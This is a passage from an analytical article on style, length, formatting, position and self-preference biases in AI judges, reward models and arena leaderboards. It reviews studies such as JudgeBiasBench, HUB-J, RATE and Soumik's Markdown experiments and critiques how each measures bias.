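The two nearly equal coefficients are weaker evidence than they appear. The labels had no category for partial support. Although the instructions reserved "irrelevant" for pages that had nothing to do with the claim, the researchers found that these cases included loosely related sources and claims that departed only slightly from the page. Some of those links may have been useful to a reader. Length could also explain the result, because longer answers contain more claims and so more citations of both kinds.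 If voters chose them for their length or thoroughness, both coefficients would be positive even if nobody had looked at the links.

In Arena's summary of the research, King, Miroyan and Wu interpret the same votes more favorably, saying that citations help people evaluate what they read and that voters trust familiar sources. They don't mention the irrelevant citations. Wikipedia is also a very familiar source, yet citations to it were the ones associated with losing.

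### What Arena did with the search ranking

Arena opened its search leaderboard on 6 August 2025. On 26 August, it dropped style control from the leaderboard's default ranking while it studied how style affects search votes, but it gave no figures.

Miroyan and colleagues' results show why a correction is risky here. Perplexity offered its Sonar Pro model in two settings, and the version that retrieved more from the web won 63.9% of its battles, compared with 57.6% for the standard version. It also wrote longer answers and cited more sources, as one would expect of a model that had read more. Length and citations are then mediators, and holding them equal would remove much of the benefit of the extra research. When the researchers corrected for length, citations and source types at once, the models' scores moved closer together, especially those of Perplexity's best models.

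Arena now publishes the search ranking with and without style control. Its public dataset has a style-controlled version for four arenas, including search (Arena). The changelog has no entry up to 26 October 2026 that reverses the August 2025 decision, so the uncorrected ranking is presumably still the default.

### One ranking per voter

Different questions call for answers of different lengths, and people asking the same question may also want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used public Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 to rank 20 models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They then compared each user's ranking with the overall one.

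The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo scores. With Bradley-Terry scores, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking misleads most people about which model would suit them.

Much of this disagreement is probably noise. These users asked an average of 59 questions each, so a typical user saw each of the 20 models only about six times. Suppose the models' true scores typically lie 100 points from the average, which is 0.58 in log-odds. A strength estimated from six fairly even battles has a standard error of about 0.8, which is larger than that. By this rough calculation, the ranking from someone who shared the average taste exactly would correlate at only about 0.57 with the true one. With 25 votes, the figure would be about 0.41. The Elo result of 0.43 is therefore close to what we might see if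 everyone had the same taste.

The Bradley-Terry result is even lower. This may be because Bradley-Terry can give an extreme score to a model that won its only battle, whereas one battle moved an Elo rating by at most 32 points. Gârbacea and colleagues think the method picks up individual tastes that Elo smooths out, but that explanation is less likely.

They also tried to predict each user's ranking from the topics and writing style of the user's questions. These predictions had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley-Terry than predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they measured the error on just 18 users, the same 18 they had used to choose the model's design, which makes the result look better than it is. How people write questions is also only indirect evidence of how they like answers to be written. Caoui's finding that voters differ mainly over style is more direct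 evidence on whether one coefficient fits everybody.

### What an average coefficient describes

A length coefficient describes how votes on one site varied with answer length, averaged over that site's voters and questions. It can correct the site's overall ranking to the extent that the effect of length is bias, but it doesn't describe how any particular reader responds to length.

Suppose half of a site's voters have a length coefficient of 0.5 and the other half don't care about length. The average is about 0.25, so the correction subtracts about 43 points from the score of a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals'. This is about right for the overall ranking, but in separate rankings for the two groups it would leave the model 43 points too high among voters who like long answers and 43 too low among the rest. Scale publishes separate rankings by region,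 language and age, but the technical report doesn't specify whether it estimates the style effects separately for each group.

The average coefficient also depends on what people ask, so it can change even if voters' tastes don't. If Search Arena's 0.334 is roughly a weighted average of the coefficients for factual questions and for everything else, the coefficient for everything else is about 0.38. On a site where half the questions were factual, the average would fall to about 0.27, which happens to match what LMSYS found for ordinary chat.

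## Rewriting one answer and asking an AI judge again

Past votes show which answers tend to win, but not whether an answer would have won with different formatting. An experiment can test this, and it is much easier to run with an AI judge than with a person. People who have compared two answers will probably recognise them when one comes back with headings added. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so a researcher can get a verdict, change the presentation of one answer and ask again.

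### One change, two verdicts

Suppose a judge compares the plain answer about keeping bread in the fridge with a rival answer and picks the rival. The researcher adds headings and bold type to the plain answer, leaves the question and the rival unchanged, and asks the judge again. If the judge now picks the rewritten answer, its verdict has reversed. The reversal rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge changes its choice after a rewrite.

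The reversal rate depends on the pairs as well as the judge. If headings raise an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.3, adding them will mostly change verdicts where the rival was ahead by less than that. The same judge will have a higher reversal rate on close pairs than on clear wins, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

The rewrite also has to keep the content the same, which is hard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a sentence made wordier. The original says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol. A judge might prefer the longer version because of the added information. Someone therefore has to check that each rewrite makes the same claims as the original, and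 even a careful rewrite can change the wording in unintended ways.

### Order and repetition

A judge that favours whichever answer comes first will seem to prefer headings if the version with headings always comes first. Testing the judge on identical answers isn't enough to rule out this bias, as Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found with three small open models in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. All three models called all 40 identical pairs ties. The researchers then showed them, in both orders, 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements.

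| Judge | Same answer won both times | Same position won both times | Tied in one order only | Tied in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama easily recognised duplicate answers, but when the wording differed, it chose almost entirely by position. A researcher who showed it each pair in only one order could have attributed those choices to any feature that always appeared in the same position.

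Judges can also contradict themselves when the answers haven't changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a judge picks one answer in 90% of runs and the other in 10%, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A reversal rate of 25% after a rewrite would then be only seven percentage points above this baseline. Researchers can estimate the baseline by asking the judge about each unchanged pair twice.

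This baseline matters even more if researchers rewrite only losing answers, because every random reversal then favours the rewritten answer and looks like a preference for the new format.

### JudgeBiasBench: separating bias from error

A judge may also pick the worse answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer claiming that the square root of 36 is 7, because 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that accepts this has made an arithmetic error unrelated to formatting. Zhou and colleagues reserve the word "bias" for systematic changes in verdict when only irrelevant features change.

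JudgeBiasBench covers 12 biases, including preferences for length, attractive formatting, confident wording, flattery and authoritative-looking citations. The test for each bias starts with 500 pairs from a dataset of human preferences and introduces the feature that bias favors. A strong language model then checked whether the change had altered which answer was better, and pairs where it had were discarded. A bias counts only when the judge had picked the right answer before the change.

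That last rule addresses a weakness in earlier work. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also modified answers automatically to measure 12 biases. According to Zhou and colleagues, it measured whether the verdict stayed the same, regardless of which answer was correct. A judge that switched from the wrong answer to the right one would therefore have counted as unreliable.

This rule will count some noise as bias unless the researchers measure the noise separately, because when a judge's first choice is right, random inconsistency can only change it to the wrong one. The automatic check could instead hide bias, because a checking model that favors headings may conclude that adding them made an answer the better one, and discard the pairs that would have revealed the bias.

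Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges, 11 that write out a verdict and seven that return a score, and found that their biases differed greatly. A list of known biases is therefore a reasonable place to start, but it may leave out the bias that most affects a particular judge.

### HUB-J: letting human disagreement suggest the biases

Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University tried to fill that gap with HUB-J, described in *Auditing the Judge* at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. HUB-J starts with pairs where people and the AI judge chose different answers, and looks for features that could explain the judge's choices. If the judge keeps picking list-heavy answers that people rejected, list formatting becomes a candidate explanation.

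Those disagreements can't show that the lists caused the judge's choices, because the judge may have overlooked mistakes in the same answers. So HUB-J measures how strongly each candidate feature affects the judge on different pairs, where the judge and people agreed. It rewrites an answer to change the feature and records whether the judge's verdict changes. It then uses a regression to estimate each feature's effect and subtracts that effect from the judge's verdicts, without retraining.

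If the judge and people agreed at the start, the judge's original verdict was right by human standards. But people had compared the original answers. If they would also have preferred the rewritten answer, the judge's reversal is not a mistake.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives figures from the team's preprint of 24 November 2026. The researchers found their candidates in 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement between people and judges, from five public datasets. They then measured these average reversal rates:

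| Feature | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The article gives 28.6% as the rate for lists alone, although EconoTimes' summary describes it as the mean across all five features. The mean of the five rates is about 16%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate for lists was 39.4%. In a separate test on held-out cases, changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time.

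EconoTimes doesn't report how often the judges contradicted themselves without a rewrite. If the pairs are similar, random inconsistency should add about the same amount to every row in the table, so it probably accounts for no more than the lowest rate, about 8 points. That would leave at least 20 points for the list rewrites.

Those 20 points may not all be due to presentation. Making a list "comprehensive" may mean adding items, and shifting an answer's focus to implementation changes its content. These two features changed verdicts most often and are also the closest to substance. Tone, jargon and narrative structure are closer to pure presentation, and changed 8% to 15% of verdicts. Rewrites that change an answer's length usually change its content too.

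Like Arena's style control, HUB-J's correction subtracts an effect estimated by regression. HUB-J has the advantage of estimating that effect from deliberately rewritten answers, so thorough answers that win on content can't inflate the estimate unless the rewrites add content.

Even so, the correction fixed only about 31.8% of the shifts that the researchers attributed to bias. If the same share applied to GPT-4o's list rewrites, its reversal rate would fall from 39.4% to about 27%. The correction may miss the rest partly because a regression subtracts an average effect, while a list may improve some answers and worsen others.

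*BiasScope* (2026) further automates the search for candidates by using a language model to find them. It validates this method on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with clear right answers. That works for mathematics or coding, but a cover letter has no right answer to check against, so human disagreement is a more useful starting point there.

### Markdown against plain prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the preference for formatting more directly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, writing each answer once in Markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. Five AI judges then chose between the two versions. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 1 means that the judge always chose Markdown and 0 means no preference.

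The table gives the scores from the journal version of the paper, averaged over both orders. The last row averages the five topics, which had ten questions each.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
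| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| All topics | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Most of the judges favored Markdown much more for technical and factual questions than for creative writing. Soumik suggests that they may be responding to a real advantage in readability. This fits the French votes, in which code blocks seemed to help on coding requests and hurt on writing tasks. But GPT-4o slightly preferred prose for coding, so the judges differ on where formatting is useful.

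The preprint reported much higher scores than the journal version, 0.76 to 0.92 compared with 0.10 to 0.76, mainly because it always put the Markdown answer first. A judge that always picked the first answer would have received the maximum score of 1. For the journal version, Soumik added the same 50 pairs in reverse order. That judge would score −1 on the reversed pairs and 0 on average across both orders.

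Low position scores on identical answers are weak evidence that position hardly matters, because judges can recognise a duplicate and call it a tie, but still choose by position when the answers differ. The small Llama model that Usami and colleagues tested shows this. Soumik had originally thought that position hardly mattered because the judges' position scores on identical answers were no more than 0.04.

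GPT-4o's score changed the most, from at least 0.76 in the preprint to 0.10 in the journal. If its verdicts in the original order stayed the same, it must have scored −0.56 or lower in the reverse order, so it usually chose prose when prose came first. Under the same assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored at least 0.60 in the reverse order, so it would have preferred Markdown in both orders.

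Order may not explain all of GPT-4o's fall. Soumik accessed the model through a general name, which OpenAI can redirect to a newer version, and the model's other verdicts also differ between the two papers. On the same 400 MT-Bench comparisons, it declared 34 ties in the preprint and 14 in the journal version.

### Longer or shorter

The length results changed even more between versions. In the preprint, all five judges preferred the shorter answer when the longer one contained padding. In the journal version, Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12).

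The reason is that the first answer, which was supposed to be an expanded version of the second, was shorter in 16 of the 50 pairs. The preprint apparently scored every vote for the first answer as a vote for length. The journal version counts the words and scores a vote as one for length only if it went to the longer answer.

If the verdicts hardly changed, we can use the two sets of scores to work out how the judges treated each kind of pair. Let Gemini 2.5 Pro's net votes for the longer answer be n in the 34 normal pairs and m in the 16 faulty ones. The preprint's score of −0.24 over 50 pairs gives n − m = −12, and the journal's 0.40 gives n + m = 20, so n = 4 and m = 16.

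| Judge | Net votes for the longer answer, 34 normal pairs | Net votes for the longer answer, 16 faulty pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −22 | 16 |

By this calculation, most of the apparent preference for longer answers comes from the 16 faulty pairs, in which the "expansion" was shorter than the original. Four of the judges chose the longer answer in almost all of these pairs, but the shorter one may well have lost content, so they could have been choosing the more complete answer. In the normal pairs, only Claude had a strong preference, and it was for the shorter answer. The judges seem to differ over padding, but the evidence that Llama and the Gemini models favor it is weak.

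Another of Soumik's tests confirms that the judges notice missing content. Soumik cut thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, and the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of the pairs.

### Which remedies raised agreement with people

Soumik compared nine ways of using a judge, including the plain prompt. Some change the prompt by asking for step-by-step reasoning or for marks on five criteria. Others ask more than once and combine the verdicts. One of these, for example, shows the judge the answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. A combined method uses both orders, step-by-step reasoning and the five criteria.

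The combined method raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on the 400 MT-Bench comparisons by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, and Llama's by 4.5 points. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, and asking with the answers in both orders raised Flash's by 4.7. None of the remedies clearly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash was the most accurate of the paid judges and the cheapest, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

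Soumik's abstract lists three of these gains as statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but a table in the paper marks only two. The difference is Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning, which is significant with the p-value from one statistical test (0.0009) but not with the p-value from another (0.004). The two larger gains, both from the combined method, are significant with either test.

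Some of Flash's improvement may have come from declaring more ties. People had called 24% of the comparisons ties, and a judge counted as correct only if it gave the same verdict as people did. Flash declared ties in only 4% of comparisons with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method. This can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude's ties fell from 24% to 12%.

More ties can also lower accuracy. In the preprint, asking about each pair in both orders made all five judges less accurate on LLMBar, a test in which one answer is always clearly better, so a tie is always wrong. Step-by-step reasoning made all five more accurate.

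A judge can agree with people more often and still reward formatting. In the preprint, the combined method lowered the average preference for Markdown from 0.84 to 0.58 across four judges, excluding Flash. But in the journal version, the same four judges average 0.49 with the plain prompt, because those scores include both orders of the answers. The reduction in the preprint could therefore have come entirely from removing the effect of position.

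### Tastes that judges share with people

To test whether the preference for Markdown was a bias, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs, in random order, and chose the version they would rather use. They picked Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that all the judges except GPT-4o are biased towards Markdown.

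The Gemini results support this better than the Llama results do, since Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at about 13 points. Two readers, one of them the researcher, are also a very small sample. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance.

A high percentage can come from a weak but consistent preference, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests of bold type. People with the same slight preference would probably choose less consistently. To show that a judge overvalues formatting, researchers would need to know how much better a plain answer's content must be before the judge chooses it.

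Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models and people on a larger scale, studying length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o produced two versions of each answer, one with more of the feature, and rewrote both so that traces of rewriting would not distinguish them. Three people chose between the versions, and the majority's choice was the human verdict. The researchers then tested four reward models and three general models used as judges.

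They measured how often a model chose the version with more of the feature, compared with how often people did, and how often the model's choice differed from the human majority on the same pair. The overall rates can match even when the choices on individual pairs differ. If a model and the human majority each choose the list version in 80% of pairs, they could still disagree on as many as 40% of pairs.

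People largely shared the models' preference for lists. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs. If the 89.5% applies to the reward models, people must have chosen the structured version at least 74% of the time. Removing the preference for lists entirely from such a model would make it agree with people less often.

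When the versions differed in vagueness or jargon, however, the reward models chose the vaguer or more technical one much more often than people did. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. For vagueness, this seems to be more a failure to recognise substance than a preference about presentation. In one example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it helps with weight and supports health. A judge that prefers the vague answer has missed that it contains less information.

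People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate, but the general models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The general models may have chosen it more often because they saw both versions side by side, whereas a reward model scores each answer alone. *The Comparative Trap* found that AI judges prefer verbosity and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compare two answers directly. The reward models had also learned from human preferences, which could explain the difference just as well.

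Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Not all of these disagreements are model errors, because when people are evenly divided, the majority vote of three people is close to random and even an ideal judge would often disagree with it.

Some of the reward models' preferences may come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer had structure. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, yet the reward models learned a much stronger preference for jargon than people showed in the controlled test. Perhaps answers with jargon more often came from people who knew the subject, or from models that were good at it.

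Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the version with more of the feature was labeled as the worse one. The average gap between how often the models and people chose that version fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. The models still disagreed with people on 32.5% of individual pairs, down from 39.4%, and their performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

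*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) instead proposes matching people's preferences directly. The method adjusts a judge's stated confidence in each answer to fit human choices, both overall and within groups, such as pairs in which the first answer is longer. If people choose the longer answer in 56% of the pairs in a group, the judge's adjusted confidence in the longer answer should average about 56% in that group. This reduced the judges' biases on five datasets and made their predictions of human choices more accurate. But by design it keeps any preference that people and judges share, so if people overvalue length, the adjusted judge will too.

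## Rewriting both answers into one style before comparing them

To find out which of two answers has the better content, a researcher can rewrite both in the same style and ask a judge to compare the rewrites. Neither answer can win this style-normalised comparison on layout or tone, provided that the rewriting leaves the content unchanged. Changing just one answer shows only how a judge reacts to features such as headings or jargon.

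Rewriting can remove stylistic features that nobody has thought to measure. Arena could correct for emoji only after someone suspected they mattered, whereas a rewrite into plain prose removes emoji, compliments and catchphrases together. Rewriting can also handle length better than a regression does. If the rewriter cuts repetition but keeps every fact, an answer with more facts stays longer and still gets credit for them.

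### The procedure, and a rewrite that spoils it

The researcher first chooses a target style, which should depend on the kind of question. Plain paragraphs suit most explanations, but they would make instructions for changing a tyre harder to follow. A strict word limit is risky because meeting it may require cutting facts from one answer and padding the other.

Next, a language model rewrites both answers using the same instruction. This should be a different model from the judge and from the two that wrote the answers, since a judge may favour its own wording. The researcher then lists the claims in each original and checks that the rewrite hasn't added, dropped or corrected any. This check includes hedges, because "may help" and "will help" are different claims. Finally, the judge compares the rewrites in both orders. It should also compare the originals, so that the researcher can see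 how rewriting affected the verdict.

Suppose someone asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. One answer is plain and correct:

> Air pressure is lower at altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature, about 90 °C at 3,000 metres. The pasta is in cooler water and needs a few more minutes.

The other looks better but contains an error:

> #### Cooking pasta at altitude 🏔️
> Great question! Here's what happens:
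> - **Air pressure** is lower in the mountains.
> - Water therefore boils at a **higher temperature**.
> - Your pasta needs **extra time**.

The target style is two plain sentences with no greeting. The plain answer already fits, and the formatted one becomes:

> Air pressure is lower in the mountains, so water boils at a lower temperature. Pasta therefore needs extra time.

| Claim | Formatted answer | Its rewrite |
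|---|---|---|
| Air pressure in the mountains | Lower | Lower |
| Boiling point of water | Higher | Lower |
| Cooking time | Longer | Longer |

The rewriter has corrected the physics error in the formatted answer without flagging it. If the judge originally preferred that answer and now calls the pair a tie, the researcher might conclude that the two answers differed only in formatting. A faithful rewrite would have kept the error, and the formatted answer should then have lost.

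When a rewrite corrects an error, the effect doesn't cancel out across the pair, because a correct answer has nothing to fix. Such corrections help weaker models more, which makes the gap in content look smaller than it is. Discarding every pair with a correction would cause a similar problem, because it would remove pairs in which an answer contained an error. It is better to redo the rewrite with the error left in.

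Real rewrites can go wrong in more obvious ways. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change only the tone of answers. One answer asked what the user meant by "task rabbit", but the more positive version began "Certainly!" and explained the service instead. When GPT-4o made another answer's tone negative, it turned a list of popular vegetables into a list of unpopular ones.

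### Whether judges prefer their own style

AI judges tend to favour their own answers, and style could be part of the reason. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text by humans and other models. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. If a judge recognises its answers by their phrasing, rewriting both answers in one style should weaken the preference.

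AI judges still strongly prefer their own answers. Arena reported in September 2026 that they choose these answers 70% more often than people do. This is a ratio, so the gap in percentage points depends on how often people choose the same answers. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, that model, acting as a judge with this bias, would choose them in 68%.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of judges' preference for their own answers depends on style. To avoid penalising a judge for writing good answers, they compared its verdicts with those of a panel of other AI models, which they called gold judges. A judge's score is the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, but the panel chose them 54.5% of the time. Its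 score of −2.2 points shows no sign of self-preference, even though it chose its own answers more often than not.

For the style test, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers to AlpacaEval questions in either an "attractive" or a humorous style. It had been one of the three gold judges, so Chen and colleagues dropped it from the panel, leaving GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives their reported scores in percentage points. The Llama models are the versions without chat training, while the Qwen models are chat-trained.

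| Judge | Other model in the pair | New style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

All four scores fell, by between 30% and 61%. Chen and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that content may explain some of what remains. But they used only 500 questions, so the drop is about four verdicts for the larger Qwen model and about ten for the larger Llama.

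Their check that the rewrites kept the same meaning was also weak. They converted one model's original and rewritten answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and plotted them in two dimensions. The two sets of points largely overlapped, which suggests that the rewrites stayed on topic. But changing "higher" to "lower" in the pasta answer would hardly move its point on the plot. The plotted answers came from the chat-trained Llama 3.1 70B, a fairly strong model that isn't in either pair in the table. The smaller models probably made more mistakes for DeepSeek to repair.

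Such repairs could produce the biggest drop in the table without any change in self-preference. Suppose the panel gives Llama 8B's answers a win rate of 31.3%, and Llama 8B picks winners at random. It will choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 18.7, although it has no preference for them. If the rewrite then improves its answers enough to raise that win rate to 42.8%, its score falls to 7.2.

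Something like this probably affects the smallest judges. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 0.5B a score of 41.7 when it judged its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's. Random judging would give the same score if the panel chose Qwen's answers 8.3% of the time, which is quite plausible. The larger models in the table are better evidence because they presumably wrote the better answers in their pairs, so random judging would give them scores below zero.

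Other researchers have found that poor judging can look like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may choose a wrong answer to a question it got wrong itself, whoever wrote that answer. They estimate that accounting for this could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers of equal quality, so that a judge choosing at random would show no bias. Among the 20 models they tested, stronger ones often showed more self-preference. Chen and colleagues had found less of it in larger models, perhaps because their measure counts small models' random choices as self-preference.

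Some self-preference would remain even after a perfect rewrite. A judge that makes the error of saying water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains will prefer an answer containing that error in any style. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) distinguishes cases where the judge's own answer is better from cases where it is wrong. It found that strong models are wrong less often, but when they are wrong, they favour their own answers more than weaker models do. Having the models reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

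Arena's figure suggests a much larger bias than the 2 or 3 points Chen and colleagues found for the larger models they tested. The two studies used different models and questions, but the comparison group may also matter, because Arena compared AI judges with people, while Chen and colleagues compared them with other AI models. If AI models tend to favor the same writing style, the panel will favor it too, and subtracting the panel's win rate will hide that preference.

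Chen and colleagues compared their panel's judgments with people's on 100 pairs of original answers from two Llama models, but not on any rewritten answers. People preferred the larger model's answers 63% of the time and the panel 66%, but the panel and the people agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. With those win rates, they would have agreed on about 54% by chance.

Another way to make two models write alike is to train them on the same examples. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which then scored 2.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions released by Meta and Alibaba, which had different training. Shared training may have reduced differences in style, but it could also have changed how well the models judge.

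### Fusing answers into one wording

In the pasta example, the wording changes but the claims should stay the same. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, instead gave a right answer and a wrong answer identical wording, so that only the claim differed. They did this to study language bias, the tendency of AI judges to choose an answer because of the language it is written in.

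The questions came from a multiple-choice test that professional translators had translated into 14 languages. The judges compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, under instructions to ignore the language. When the question was in English and the two answers were in different languages, most judges tended to prefer the English answer, whether or not it was correct.

A possible explanation is that judges prefer text that is familiar to them. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each word from the words before it. If a model gave every word a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. But an answer can have high perplexity just because the model would have phrased it differently, so Zhou, Luo and colleagues tried to remove differences in phrasing before measuring perplexity.

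They first had the judge model answer the question in its own words, without seeing the options. GPT-4.1 then wrote two otherwise identical versions of that response, one containing the right option and one the wrong option. Finally, the researchers calculated the judge model's perplexity on only the words that differed.

One of the judges, M-Prometheus-14B, tended to prefer the more familiar answer, meaning the one with lower perplexity. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences. Adding the answer's language to the regression explained more of that variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The improvement was much smaller for Chinese.

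Zhou, Luo and colleagues conclude that familiarity can't fully explain language bias. That seems likely, but their estimate of the remaining bias may be too high. If perplexity is a noisy measure of familiarity, some of familiarity's effect will show up in the regression as an effect of language. They acknowledge this problem and say there were too many fused answers to check by hand.

Their example shows how fusion can go wrong. The question is what it means to call an action intrinsically permissible. The model's natural response ended with "regardless of its consequences", and GPT-4.1 kept that phrase in both versions. In the wrong version, the action is therefore permissible only because of its effects, regardless of its consequences, which is a contradiction.

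This contradiction has little effect on the perplexity figure, because the phrase comes after the words being measured and the model predicts each word only from earlier ones. It would matter a lot if a judge had to choose between the two versions, since the wrong one now contradicts itself. The judges in this study voted on the original options, so the results don't show whether rewriting answers in a shared wording makes verdicts fairer.

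### RATE: comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Even a rewrite that keeps every claim can introduce other changes, such as smoother grammar or more typical AI phrasing. Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to stop those changes from distorting measurements of what reward models favour. The method rewrites each answer twice. To measure the effect of length, for example, GPT-4o lengthens a short answer and then shortens the result. RATE compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original.

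Let R be the reward, y the original answer, and Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) its rewrites with and without the feature. For an answer that starts without the feature, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and for one that starts with it,

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

RATE averages these differences over all the answers. Reber and colleagues also recommend looking separately at answers that have the feature and answers that lack it, because adding a feature may not have the same effect as removing it.

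Suppose each reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the feature and the content and one that depends on traces. Comparing the original with a single rewrite gives the feature's effect plus the difference between the original's quirks and the rewriter's traces. Comparing two rewrites gives the feature's effect plus the difference between two sets of traces from the same rewriter, which should average out to zero.

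Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gets the correct answer of zero.

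As the number of typos increased, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, and so did the naive estimate, which compares the average scores of reviews with and without the feature. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. The method is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

### How much of length's effect remains

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three reward models, including FsfairX and OffsetBias. Naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for positive tone. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias people see in reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement.

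Eight randomly chosen answers printed in their appendix show how the estimates can differ. The answers are explanations written by Reddit users. The scores come from the reward model ArmoRM and are multiplied by 1,000 here. The last two columns show how much higher the longer version scored than the shorter one.

| Topic | Original length | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Effect of length, single rewrite | Effect of length, RATE |
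|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting games | Short | 116.7 | 154.6 | 147.4 | 37.9 | 7.3 |
| Solid-state drives | Short | 133.9 | 173.5 | 163.3 | 39.7 | 10.3 |
| Aluminium foil | Short | 78.6 | 95.4 | 104.1 | 16.8 | −8.7 |
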